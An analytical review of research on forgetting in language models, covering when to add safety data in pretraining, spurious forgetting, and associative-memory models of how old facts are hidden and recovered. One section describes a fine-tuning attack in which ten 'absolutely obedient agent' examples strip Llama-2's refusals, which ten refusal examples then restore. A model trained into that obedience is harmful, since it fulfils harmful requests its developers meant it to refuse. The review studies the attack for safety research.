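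This comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments, because a partial return to the pretrained model would produce the same pattern. Suppose two examples both have a loss of 1.0 after stage 2, but the pretrained model had a loss of 1.2 on the familiar one and 1.8 on the unfamiliar one. If stage 3 undoes a quarter of the improvement on each, the losses rise by 0.05 and 0.20, so the unfamiliar example shows four times as much forgetting. Familiar examples may also resemble ordinary text more closely, in which case later training would rehearse them.

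### Safety training at different times

Loss on music is very different from the behaviour that developers want a chat model to keep. A model can have a low average loss because it predicts common words and formats well, and still mispredict the few tokens that determine whether it refuses a request. The models in the controlled experiments were also trained on little text, about 20 tokens per weight at the larger size, a small fraction of what Olmo 3 had, so they probably had more spare capacity for new features. Feng and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning in stage 3, so the benefit might be smaller with reinforcement learning, which often causes less forgetting.

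Experiments with safety data measure behaviour more directly. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. They introduced safety data at the start, after 20% of the tokens or after 60%, and trained only on safe text before that point. The safety data included harmful web text rewritten to explain the dangers, and harmful requests paired with refusals. In one version, a special tag also marked harmful passages.

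After pretraining, every model received the same instruction tuning, which included safety examples, and then trained for one pass on a set of school mathematics problems. Sam and colleagues measured how often the models complied with harmful requests at each stage. They sampled answers both normally and with SafeBeam, which generates several possible continuations and discards those most likely to lead to the harmful-content tag. The table shows which starting point gave the safest model.

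| Test | Ordinary sampling | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | Start |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | Start |
| After mathematics | 20% | Start |
| Attacks optimized against each model | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

The earliest start was therefore not always best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow rules about safety. SafeBeam, however, depends on the model connecting the tag with harmful text, and an early start gives the model more time to learn that connection.

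An earlier start also means more safety data. Models that began seeing it at 0%, 20% and 60% of training had 600, 480 and 240 billion tokens left. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more safety data did not consistently make the models safer, so quantity can't explain all the results. It could still explain the advantage of an early start with SafeBeam. Three starting points are also too few to locate the best time precisely.

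Learning a behaviour in both pretraining and post-training may also protect it. *Beyond Safe Data* compared models that learned to reflect on the safety of their answers in both stages with models that learned this only in post-training. Both kinds withstood harmless fine-tuning. When fine-tuned to be unsafe, the models that had learned the behaviour only in post-training quickly lost it, while the others kept more of it.

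The linear model does not obviously predict this last result, because harmful fine-tuning data should activate many of the same features as the safety data. The models trained in both stages also had more practice, which may partly explain why they did better.

Tice and colleagues found that their synthetic documents changed the pretrained models most when added late in training. They suggest that developers may get most of the benefit without adding such documents early.

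Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, controlled the amount of data more closely. They added short first-person reflections to about 10% of pretraining documents, each evaluating its document against a written set of values. One model with 3 billion weights learned to write the reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens of pretraining. Another learned to write them only in midtraining, from the same documents. Both models were trained to predict the same tokens and then went through the same stage 2.

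With the same content in the same quantity, the model that started early followed the written values better than the one that started in midtraining, and it chose the risky action less often in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Its advantage in the dilemmas was 19 percentage points, compared with about 4 in an earlier pair of models with 1.7 billion weights and 100 billion tokens of pretraining. But the model that started in midtraining was at least as good at resisting attempts to get around its safety training. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure may strengthen refusals.

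These tests came after stage 2, so they show how well early learning survived post-training, not how well it would survive later fine-tuning. The benefits shrank when Minder and colleagues post-trained on ordinary answers instead of answers that expressed the same values in the same first-person voice.

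## Spurious forgetting: performance lost, knowledge kept

A model that does worse on old material after further training may have lost what it learned, or it may still store the knowledge and fail to use it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out that accuracy at a single point in training doesn't show which has happened. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where performance falls but the knowledge survives. Their experiment with invented biographies is strong evidence that this happens. Their most striking result, in which ten examples restored a chat model's refusals, is much weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to refuse again.

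### Stored and accessible memory

Psychologists have long made the same distinction for people. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, had people study a list of 12, 24 or 48 words, with one, two or four words from each of several named categories. People who saw the category names again during the test recalled more words than people who didn't, especially when the list was long and had few words per category. Tulving and Pearlstone concluded that many of the words people had failed to recall without the names were still in memory, or "available", but not "accessible".

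A category name can also help someone guess, so a test like this needs a comparison with people who never saw the list. Tests of language models have the same problem.

Failing one test is weak evidence that a memory has gone, because what people can retrieve varies with the occasion and the cue. Koriat (2000) describes a 1967 experiment in which people studied a list of words and then tried to recall it three times in a row. They recalled only about half of the words on all three attempts. Recognition is usually easier than recall, but Tulving's *When is recall higher than recognition?* reports an exception. Sixteen people learned 48 pairs of words until they had got the whole list right twice. They later failed to recognise about 10% of the second words when they saw them without their partners.

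Savings, meaning faster relearning, can reveal a memory that no cue brings back. If someone needed 20 rounds to learn a list and 12 to relearn it, the savings are $1 - 12/20 = 40\%$. Relearning should be compared with learning a new list of equal difficulty, because people also get better at learning lists. In spontaneous recovery, a memory returns without relearning. For example, people recovering from some brain injuries regain many of the recent memories they seemed to have lost.

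Researchers soon looked for similar effects in neural networks. In 1989, Hetherington and Seidenberg reran McCloskey and Cohen's addition experiment under different conditions and got very different results. They also looked at savings, the quick relearning that French's review describes.

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, gave each connection two weights, a slow one for lasting knowledge and a fast one that decayed towards zero. Their network learned one set of associations and then another, which disrupted the first. Rehearsing just a few of the original associations brought back the rest, because the fast weights temporarily cancelled the changes that the later learning had made. An ordinary language model has no fast weights, but the same test can still be used. Researchers can retrain the model on part of the old material, then measure its performance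 on the part left out.

### The biography experiment

Zheng and colleagues ran this test on a language model trained from scratch, so they knew exactly which facts it had seen. They invented people with six attributes each: birthday, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. The model went through three phases of training.

| Phase | Training data | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Biographies of 100,000 people | 80,000 |
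| Old task | Questions and answers about 50,000 of the same people | 62,500 |
| New task | Questions and answers about 20,000 new people | 62,500 |

The old task taught the model to answer questions using facts it had already learned from the biographies. The new task used the same kinds of question, but the model also had to learn the facts.

Accuracy on the old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps of the new task. By then, at 48 questions per step, the model had seen 7,200 of the 120,000 new questions, or 6% of one pass.

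To find out whether the facts were still there, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from throughout training and retrained each for one pass on half of the old task's data. They then tested each copy on the other half, which covered different people. Copies from the first 150 steps of the new task recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy from the end recovered to 96%.

The retraining could not have taught the model the test answers. Zheng and colleagues had drawn each person's attributes at random (except that the employer determined the employer's city), so knowing one person's university doesn't help predict another's. With 300 universities and 200 birth cities, a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero however well it had relearned to answer questions. The recovered scores also use a stricter measure than the curve for the fall. They count an answer as correct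 only if every token is right, while the curve shows the average probability of the first correct token.

However, retraining on half of the old task meant 150,000 questions, or about 3,100 steps at the same batch size, roughly twenty times as many as the collapse took. The experiment shows that the facts survived, but not that they were easy to recover. The drop from nearly 100% to 96% suggests that a small share of them disappeared during the long new task.

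Zheng and colleagues summarise their idea as "Task Performance = Task Alignment + Underlying Knowledge", where task alignment is the ability to apply knowledge to a given kind of task. A product would fit better than a sum, because a model that lacks either one scores close to zero. They also give a formal definition. Write $L_A$ for the loss on old task A, $M_A$ for the model after learning A, and $M_B$ for the same model after further training on task B. Forgetting is spurious if

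$$L_A(M_B) \gg L_A(M_A) \quad\text{and}\quad L_A(M_{A'}) = L_A(M_A),$$

where $M_{A'}$ is $M_B$ after training on a third dataset that shares no knowledge with A or B. Read strictly, the equality would rule out a recovery to 96%, so in practice forgetting is spurious to some degree. The condition on the third dataset matters more, since without it any successful retraining would count as proof of hidden knowledge.

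The collapse also occurred when the model learned five new tasks in a row, and when the new questions asked for two attributes at once. It was slight when each new task covered only 20 or 200 people, but grew with the number of people. Lower learning rates delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. With the AdamW optimizer, it came after about 200 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and after 1,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. With plain gradient descent, halving the rate doubled the delay from about 3,000 steps to 6,000. The timing with gradient descent suggests that the collapse comes once the weights have moved a certain distance, as one would expect from the classical theory.

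It is less clear what the model lost. The new task asked the same six questions as the old one, so the model can hardly have forgotten how to answer questions in general. Zheng and colleagues propose that the two tasks need different task alignments even though they look alike. Another possibility is that a single shift affected all the old facts and hid them together.

### Weight angles and the theory of orthogonal updates

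Zheng and colleagues looked for the cause in the directions the weights moved. For each phase of training, they took the change in a weight matrix and found the directions that accounted for 99% of it. They measured the average angle between the directions from one phase and their projections onto the space spanned by the directions from another. An angle near 0° means the two phases changed the matrix within the same space, and an angle near 90° means they changed it in almost unrelated directions.

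The first 150 steps of the new task changed the weights in nearly the same space as the old task had. Later steps changed them in a clearly different space, especially in the lower layers, which are closest to the input. The gradients of the two tasks also pointed in opposite directions at the start. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the early steps undo the old task alignment and the later steps build a new one while storing the new facts.

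The angles are hard to interpret without a baseline. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random direction makes an angle $\theta$ with a subspace of $r$ dimensions, where $\cos^2\theta$ is about $r/d$. The matrices in this model had 768 dimensions. If one phase of training had spread its changes over 700 of them, a random direction would make an angle of only about 17° with that subspace, compared with about 75° for a 50-dimensional subspace. Phases of different lengths may well spread their changes over different numbers of dimensions. Comparing them with random updates of the same rank would show how much of the pattern is not explained by rank alone.

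The accompanying theory uses a simplified network with $L$ linear layers. Each layer adds a small adjustment to its input:

$$X^{l} = X^{l-1} + W^{l} X^{l-1}.$$

Here $X^{l}$ holds the features after layer $l$, with one column per example. Zheng and colleagues assume that the size of each $W^l$ is at most a small number $\delta$, and that new training changes it by some $\Delta W^l$ of size at most $\epsilon$. They also assume that $(W^l)^\top \Delta W^l = 0$, so the new training writes only to directions that the layer did not write to before. It follows that the new adjustment is orthogonal to the old one, because

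$$(W^l X^{l-1})^\top(\Delta W^l X^{l-1}) = (X^{l-1})^\top (W^l)^\top \Delta W^l X^{l-1} = 0.$$

They infer that the features move sideways but keep their main direction of variation, so the output can change a lot without any loss of knowledge.

This doesn't follow, because a layer passes on its input as well as the adjustment, and the input is the larger part. Take a layer with two units, where $W$ adds 10% to the first unit and nothing to the second, and $\Delta W$ adds 1% to the second. This satisfies the assumption, but if the inputs vary mostly in the second unit, the shift lies entirely along the main direction of variation. The formal result only bounds the component of the shift along that direction, at order $\delta + \epsilon$. The whole shift from one layer's update is at most of order $\epsilon$, so the bound holds for any small update, whatever its direction. Even a stable main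 direction would not guarantee that individual facts survive, since telling one person from another may depend on much finer differences. The evidence that knowledge survives in this experiment is therefore the retraining test.

### Freezing the lower layers

The theory also gives an upper limit on how far the final features can move. To first order, this limit is proportional to the number of layers that change, so freezing half of the layers should halve it. The limit would be the same whichever half was frozen, but Zheng and colleagues chose the lower layers because the near-orthogonal changes appeared mainly there. They froze these layers and the input embeddings during training on the new task and compared the result with other remedies. The table gives final accuracy in percent. For each existing method, it shows the best old-task result among versions that reached at least 99% accuracy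 on the new task.

| Method | Old task | New task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| Gradient projection | 13.3 | 99.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Replay of questions the model generated | 18.9 | 99.9 |
| Subtracting part of the early weight change | 22.6 | 99.4 |
| Freezing the lowest seven layers | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |

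Freezing did twice as well as the best alternative that used no old data, though it prevented only a little over a third of the loss. The 44.2% figure also includes the effect of early stopping, which ended training once accuracy on the new task passed 99%. With eight frozen layers, this raised old-task accuracy from 39.7% to 42.5%.

To test gradient projection, Zheng and colleagues recorded the direction of the first 150 steps in ten runs, then trained the model while blocking the average of those directions. This barely helped because the directions differed too much between runs, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.4. The model can evidently undo the old alignment in many ways. Replaying generated questions failed because fewer than 20% of them were usable.

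The best number of layers to freeze varied between tasks. On a series of ten fact-editing tasks, freezing one layer after the first task raised the average score of a Llama model from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six layers throughout lowered it to 51.5%. Freezing can also protect old behaviour simply by preventing new learning. When Zheng and colleagues trained a chat model to obey every request, freezing six layers cut the share of harmful requests it fulfilled from 99.8% to 1.15%.

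### Scores below chance

Some scores in ordinary models fall too low for lost knowledge to explain them. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. Its accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 84.3% to 8.8%. A model that knew nothing could still score about 50% by guessing, so Llama had probably stopped answering in the expected form, as some of Harmon and colleagues' code-trained models did.

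A rebound is better evidence that an ability has survived. Zheng and colleagues also trained the Llama model on TRACE, the sequence of eight varied tasks. The second task was to classify the tone of statements about monetary policy.

| After training on | Accuracy on monetary policy |
|---|---|
| Monetary policy (task 2) | 71.3% |
| Meeting summaries (task 3) | 29.8% |
| Computer code (task 4) | 37.1% |
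| Science questions (task 5) | 0.0% |
| Arithmetic (task 6) | 62.4% |

The model can't have learned to judge monetary policy statements from arithmetic problems, so it must still have had most of that ability when its score was zero. It may have had the ability before the sequence began, rather than learning it from task 2. Testing the model before the first task would show how much of the recovered ability it learned during the sequence.

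### Ten refusals

The safety experiment starts from an attack that Qi and colleagues devised. Zheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten harmless examples in which the assistant calls itself an absolutely obedient agent and does what the user asks. They went through the examples ten times, taking ten gradient steps in total. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses fell from 100% to 0.2%.

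They then took ten harmful requests from a different source and collected the original model's refusals to them. Ten more training steps on these refusals, at the same learning rate, brought the share of safe responses back to about 99%. Zheng and colleagues find it implausible that ten examples could wipe out safety training on more than 100,000 examples, and see the recovery as a sign that the safety training was still there.

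The fast recovery doesn't establish that the knowledge was kept. Ten examples were also enough to make the model obedient, so the same reasoning would imply that obedience had been in the model all along. The initial drop in performance is also plausible under the classical theory, because the interference formula doesn't account for the amount of earlier practice.

Refusing is also a general rule that a model can learn from ten examples, whereas an invented person's birthday can't be inferred from other people's biographies. All ten training answers begin with "I cannot" or "I apologize, but I cannot", so the model had little to learn, and it could rely on pretraining to recognise harmful requests. Under the formal definition, the experiment doesn't qualify as a test of spurious forgetting, because the retraining data shares its central rule with the original safety training.

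*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that task alignment mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. This would explain why alignment is so easy to lose and restore. But such a limited effect would also make refusing easy to learn for the first time, so it isn't evidence that knowledge survived rather than being learned anew.

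Zheng and colleagues don't report the control this experiment needs, which is a model that never had safety training but receives the same ten refusals. Both models should first go through the same instruction tuning, with refusals included for only one, and then the same training in obedience. If the control also reached 99%, the ten examples would be enough to explain the recovery. If it reached, say, 40%, the difference would be evidence of savings.

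Huang and colleagues found that safety training leaves traces after it is reversed. These traces help explain the recovery after ten refusals, but the finding doesn't show how much of the recovery they account for.

The evaluation should also include harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100% on AdvBench. The ten refusals may have encouraged the model to refuse everything. In one of them, the question is "How can I legally evict a tenant?" and the response declines to explain how to evict someone illegally. Zheng and colleagues did not report how the recovered model handled harmless requests.

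### Prompts, suffixes and probes

Other researchers have looked for hidden abilities without retraining the model. Every test gives the model some help, and that help affects how strongly a success suggests that the knowledge was still stored in the model.

| Test | Help given | What success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on other facts | The question format, but none of the test answers | The weights still store the facts |
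| Retraining on the same rule | Examples of the rule | The model can follow the rule; storage only if it learns faster than a control |
| A new prompt for all questions | The same text for every question | The model can still do the task, if the text doesn't explain it |
| Part of the correct reasoning | The opening of a worked answer | The model can finish the reasoning |
| A suffix searched for each question | Text optimized with the right answer in view | Some input produces the right answer |
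| A linear probe | Labelled examples of the old task | The features still distinguish the classes |

*Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses "pseudo forgetting" for cases where the old instructions no longer activate an ability that the model still has. Pseudo forgetting differs from spurious forgetting mainly in its remedy, since changing the prompt should restore the ability without any change to the weights.

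Sun and colleagues trained five models, with 0.5 to 13 billion weights, on 15 classification tasks in sequence. The models learned to explain their reasoning before they answered. Some of their later wrong answers plainly came from other tasks. When asked whether one sentence followed from another, one model answered "Health and Wellness", a label from a task about sorting questions by topic.

In their first test, Sun and colleagues gave the models the opening of a correct explanation and had them finish it. Accuracy rose with the length of the opening. To return reliably to their earlier accuracy on two tasks, the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model needed 40% of the explanation, and the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen model needed 80%. Openings that long may give the answer away. GPT-4o judged that the first 20% of the explanation left the answer open in about 95% of cases, but the first 60% left it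 open in only 30%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this test can't show whether a model kept the ability or just benefited from the hint.

For their second test, they searched for meaningless suffixes to add to the instructions. For each task, they took 100 questions that a model had answered correctly before the later training and wrongly after it. A search program then adjusted the tokens in each question's suffix until the model was likely to produce either the right answer or the first 20% of a correct explanation. With these suffixes, the models answered over 90% of the questions correctly. Sun and colleagues call this direct evidence that the models had not forgotten.

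The search could have supplied the answers, though. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 300 bits of information, while a choice among three answers takes less than two bits. The suffixes look meaningless to people, but the program chose them for their effect on the model, using a method that other researchers had developed for attacking chat models. It would help to search for suffixes that produce a wrong answer, and to run the same search on a model that never learned the task. A single suffix that was found on some questions and worked on others would be more convincing, since it couldn't contain the individual answers.

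Sun and colleagues also found that the models' wrong explanations depended less on the instructions than their right ones did. This fits their account, but a model that had lost the ability might also ignore the instructions. They also report that replaying old data greatly reduced forgetting, which they take as further support. But replay during training can prevent a loss, so this result doesn't show what would have survived without it.

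The idea has an earlier version. By Sun and colleagues' account, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed in 2024 that a language model first infers which task a prompt calls for and then applies the matching ability. Fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new tasks, so the model may stop using an ability that it still has. Sun and colleagues write the idea as

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_c P(\text{answer} \mid c)\,P(c \mid \text{prompt}),$$

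where $c$ ranges over the model's abilities. Suppose one ability gives the right answer 90% of the time and the others never do. If the model applies it to 95% of prompts, its accuracy is about 86%. If fine-tuning lowers that share to 10%, accuracy falls to 9% although the ability is unchanged. A different prompt that raised the share to 90% would bring accuracy back to 81%. Sun and colleagues say that the evidence for this hypothesis came from synthetic data and small models.

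Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads Collapse, Features Stay*, look inside the network instead. They divide an image classifier into the layers that compute features and a final layer, the head, that turns features into labels. Shallow forgetting is the fall in the network's own accuracy on an old task. Deep forgetting is the fall in the accuracy of a linear probe, a simple classifier that the researchers train on the features while keeping the rest of the network fixed. If the network's accuracy falls from 90% to 30% while the probe's falls only from 92% to 88%, most of the forgetting is in the head. (This is unrelated to the "shallow alignment" of *Real Time Detection*, which concerns the first tokens of an answer.)

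In their experiments, replaying a small number of old images prevented most deep forgetting. Preventing shallow forgetting took far more images, and the gap between the two closed only when the networks replayed nearly all the old data. Lanzillotta and colleagues explain that the head can separate a few stored images in many ways, most of which fit the rest of the old images badly. The gap was much smaller in networks with a separate head for each task.

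A probe is trained on labelled examples from the old task, so it can succeed by learning the task itself. This matters most for pretrained networks, where Lanzillotta and colleagues found almost no deep forgetting. Pretraining may have given these networks features that distinguished the classes before they learned the old task. The probe's success would then show that general features had lasted, but it would be little evidence that the network had kept anything it learned from the old task. Running the same probe before training on the old task would show how well it can do with the pretrained features alone.

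Hidden features may not last indefinitely either. In their theory, which covers networks trained until their features settle, the remaining signal from an old class lies in directions that the current tasks don't use. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, multiplies the average signal there by $1-\eta\lambda$ per step, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. With $\eta = 10^{-4}$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the signal would take about 69,000 steps to halve. Most fine-tuning runs are far shorter, so a short stage 3 would leave most of it in place.

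## How a shift common to all old facts can hide them

Zheng and colleagues had to retrain their model on old questions before its old facts came back, but in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, a network recovered some old facts while training only on new ones. Recall of these old facts collapsed, recovered, and then slowly declined. The paper attributes the collapse to a shift that moves all the old facts together, and the later decline to small changes that differ from fact to fact.

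### Collapse, recovery and erosion

The researchers trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, on biographies of 4,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, but the researchers randomly split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers from the second. The researchers trained the network on both groups together until it recalled every fact, then only on 500 new people whose answers all came from the second half.

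Recall of group A fell to 53% within 30 steps, climbed back to 93%, and then declined to 75%. In a version of the network without feedforward layers (the layers that process each token separately), recall of group A fell to 12%. Recall of group B, which shared its possible answers with the new people, barely changed during the collapse. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall did not collapse, and the network still recalled 94% of the old facts after 1,000 steps.

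The network had learned groups A and B in a single stage, so the order of learning can't explain why one collapsed and the other didn't. For the same reason, the experiment doesn't test whether order matters.

In an earlier experiment, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) found a similar collapse, which they reported in *How do language models learn facts?* When they trained a network on new people, its recall of old biographies collapsed in the first few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new people. They described the old knowledge as erased. The network's attention patterns, which determine which words it draws on, hardly changed, and a tiny network with no attention layers behaved in much the same way, so they attributed the problem to the network's memory for facts. The new people apparently had the same possible answers as the old ones, so a separate set of answers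 can't be the only cause of a rapid collapse.

### A minimal model of the collapse

To explain the pattern, *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* uses an associative memory, which stores pairs of keys and values and produces the value when given the key. The key stands for a question about a person, and the value for the answer. The key of fact $i$ is

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i .$$

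The vector $\mu$ is the same for every fact, much as questions about different people's birthplaces share the same wording. The vector $e_i$ is a random direction specific to fact $i$. Both have length 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. The main simulations use $\alpha = 0.5$ and 128 dimensions. Random directions in so many dimensions are almost at right angles, so the inner product of any two keys is close to $\alpha$.

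The memory multiplies a key by a weight matrix to get a hidden state, $h_i$. A normalization step then rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, as language models do between layers. A second matrix, the readout, turns the result into a score for each of 32 possible answers. Group A, group B and the set of new facts contain 128 facts each, with the answers divided as in the transformer. During training on the new facts, recall of group A fell from almost 100% to 17%, recovered to about 56%, and was 51% after 5,000 steps.

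While the memory learns $n$ new facts, the hidden state of an old fact $a$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_b (k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b ,$$

where $\delta_b$ is the gradient of the loss on new fact $b$ with respect to its hidden state. This is the interference formula again, with each new fact's error multiplied by its overlap with the old fact. Because every overlap is close to $\alpha$, all the old hidden states move in nearly the same way, at about $-\alpha$ times the average of $\delta_b$. This movement is the common shift.

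The shift comes early because the memory learns what the new facts have in common much faster than it learns each one. A new fact's own error changes its hidden state with a weight of $1/n$, or 1/128. Any part of the error that all the new facts share has a weight of $\alpha$, or 1/2, which is 64 times as large. At first, the main thing they share is that their answers are all in the second half. The memory therefore learns to favour that half long before it learns which answer goes with which key, and it favours that half for old keys too.

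At the lowest point of the collapse, 82% of the memory's answers for group A came from the wrong half. But among the 16 answers that group A used, the right one still scored highest for 93% of the facts. The new answers usually outscored the old ones, but the order of the old answers had hardly changed.

### How normalization reverses the shift

A hidden state has a part along the shared direction, with length $s$, and an individual part, with length $\sigma$. After normalization, only the ratio of these lengths matters. If they are equal, the individual part is 71% as long as the whole rescaled state (the lengths combine by Pythagoras, so the two percentages don't add up to 100%). If $s$ is three times $\sigma$, the individual part is only 32% as long as the whole.

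Early in training, the individual part of a new fact points to a wrong answer, often with high confidence. Lengthening the shared part then lowers the loss because it reduces the wrong answer's influence. Once the individual part points to the right answer, shortening the shared part lowers the loss. The same training then begins to undo the shift, and the old facts return because their hidden states contain the same shared part.

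If all the new facts have the same $s$ and $\sigma$, the shift changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt} = \alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}} ,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. The margin $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how much the shared direction favours the right answers over the memory's current predictions, averaged over the new facts. The margin $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts, and is negative while they point to wrong answers. Everything outside the brackets is positive, so the sign depends on $\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\gamma_{\text{ind}}$. Here are some made-up values with $\sigma = 1$:

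| New facts | $s$ | $\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ | $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ | $\sigma\gamma_{\text{sh}} - s\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidently wrong | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 | Grows |
| Mostly right | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 | Shrinks |
| Almost perfect | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.01 − 0.02 = −0.01 | Barely shrinks |

With the margins in the last two rows, the shift would settle at 0.2 if training continued long enough. But both margins approach zero as the errors disappear, so the shift may stop well before it reaches 0.2.

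Part of the bias towards the new answers is in the readout, which comes after the normalization step, so nothing reverses the changes there. When the researchers froze the readout during training on the new facts, recall of group A recovered to 61% instead of 56%.

### What happens without each ingredient

The full pattern appears only when the keys have a shared part, the new answers are concentrated in one region, and there is normalization.

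| Ingredient removed | Effect on the old facts |
|---|---|
| Shared part of the keys ($\alpha = 0$) | No common shift; each fact changes separately |
| Concentrated answers | The hidden states still move together, but the push towards the second half is ten times weaker and the collapse largely disappears |
| Normalization | The shift grows at the rate $\alpha\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, and nothing pulls it back |

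Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the first ingredient using Qwen 2.5, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion weights. They taught it that invented places were in real countries. Some places had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes for names. After 10,000 new facts, the model's accuracy on old facts fell by 10.3 percentage points with the realistic names and 2.1 with the codes. Names that were partly code fell in between. After a million new facts, the loss was 39 points with realistic names and at most 4 with codes.

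These results support the idea that similar keys cause forgetting, but not necessarily through a common shift. Kaplan and colleagues, who also model the network as an associative memory, divide the disturbance into a bias that fades as the model learns the new facts and a fluctuation that differs from one old fact to another. In their account, the fluctuation grows with the number of new facts, so most of the damage from learning many facts would be closer to erosion.

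### Why erosion is not reversed

Erosion comes from small differences in how much the keys overlap. A new key may overlap slightly more with one old key than with another, so the two old hidden states move slightly differently. These differences are random, and no term in their equation pulls a fact back towards its original position, so they accumulate for as long as the new facts produce errors.

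Their typical size is about $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/d}$ times the size of the weight change, excluding the part of the change that acts on the shared direction. This factor is 1/16 in the minimal model, so a single old fact loses little at first. When the memory got one of group A's facts wrong, it returned the answer of the most similar new fact twice as often as that of a randomly picked new fact.

The researchers separated the two processes by removing the shared direction from every update during training. The memory still learned the new facts and the collapse disappeared, but preventing this temporary loss of access did not reduce the lasting loss. Recall of the old facts was 45% after 5,000 steps, compared with 51% under ordinary training.

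Replaying a few facts had a similarly limited benefit. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts in group A raised recall of the others at the lowest point of the collapse from 17% to 50%, because it countered the shift common to all the old facts. By the end of training, recall of the others was only 62%, compared with 54% without replay, because replaying one fact does little to repair damage specific to another.

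### Subtracting the shift in the transformer

The minimal model predicts that undoing the common shift should restore the old facts. To test this in the transformer, the researchers measured how much the score of each possible answer had changed since the start of training on the new people. For each attribute, they averaged these changes over group A and subtracted the average from each person's scores.

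When recall was at its lowest, this correction raised it from 53% to 99% in the network with feedforward layers. It also removed the collapse in the other network, leaving only a slow decline. The correction can't have supplied the individual answers, because it was the same for all 2,000 people. It reveals which half of the answers group A used, but each half had more than 60 answers, so a guess within the right half would rarely be correct. This makes the correction a better test of stored knowledge than a suffix optimized for each question.

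The opposite test kept the average change and discarded the changes specific to each fact. Recall still collapsed and recovered, but the collapse was shallower than in the trained network, especially with feedforward layers. The common shift reduces the right answers' lead, and the fact-specific changes then push many of those answers into second place. Without the common shift, the fact-specific changes were too small to cause a collapse.

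To find which weights caused the shift, the researchers also restored different sets of attention weights in the network without feedforward layers. Restoring the weights that write information removed 84% of the shift, while restoring those that control where the network attends removed 11%. This agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' finding that attention patterns stay stable.

The old facts began to return once the network had learned enough of the new ones, not after a fixed number of steps. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the collapse reached its lowest point anywhere from step 34 to step 100, but the network had always learned between 36% and 44% of the new facts by then. With 125 new people instead of 500, that share was 89%, and the collapse was shallower. Zheng and colleagues also saw only a slight collapse when each new task covered few people.

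Higher learning rates made the collapse deeper. The equations don't predict this, because they model training as a continuous process in which the learning rate changes only the speed.

### The same test in OLMo 2

The transformer met the model's conditions by design, but a real language model's keys depend on what it learned from ordinary text. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with OLMo 2 1B, measuring old knowledge with 422 facts from a standard collection. They trained copies of OLMo on two kinds of new facts, with no replay. Some facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, and others were about real products whose manufacturers OLMo didn't know. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

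An invented person's name gives no hint of their employer, but a product's name may suggest what kind of company makes it. The minimal model predicts that the shift will reverse only for the invented people, because each of their facts has to be learned separately. For products, the shared direction still helps the model choose among manufacturers, so training is less likely to remove it.

Recall of the old facts first rose from 87% to about 93% in both runs. For most of the facts it initially missed, the model already assigned the right answer a higher probability than other possible answers, but it continued the sentence with something other than an answer. Training on statements of fact made it more likely to give an answer.

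When the model then trained on facts about the invented people, its recall of the old facts collapsed, partly recovered as it learned about those people, and then gradually declined. When it trained on the products, recall of the old facts kept falling, even after the model had learned every new fact.

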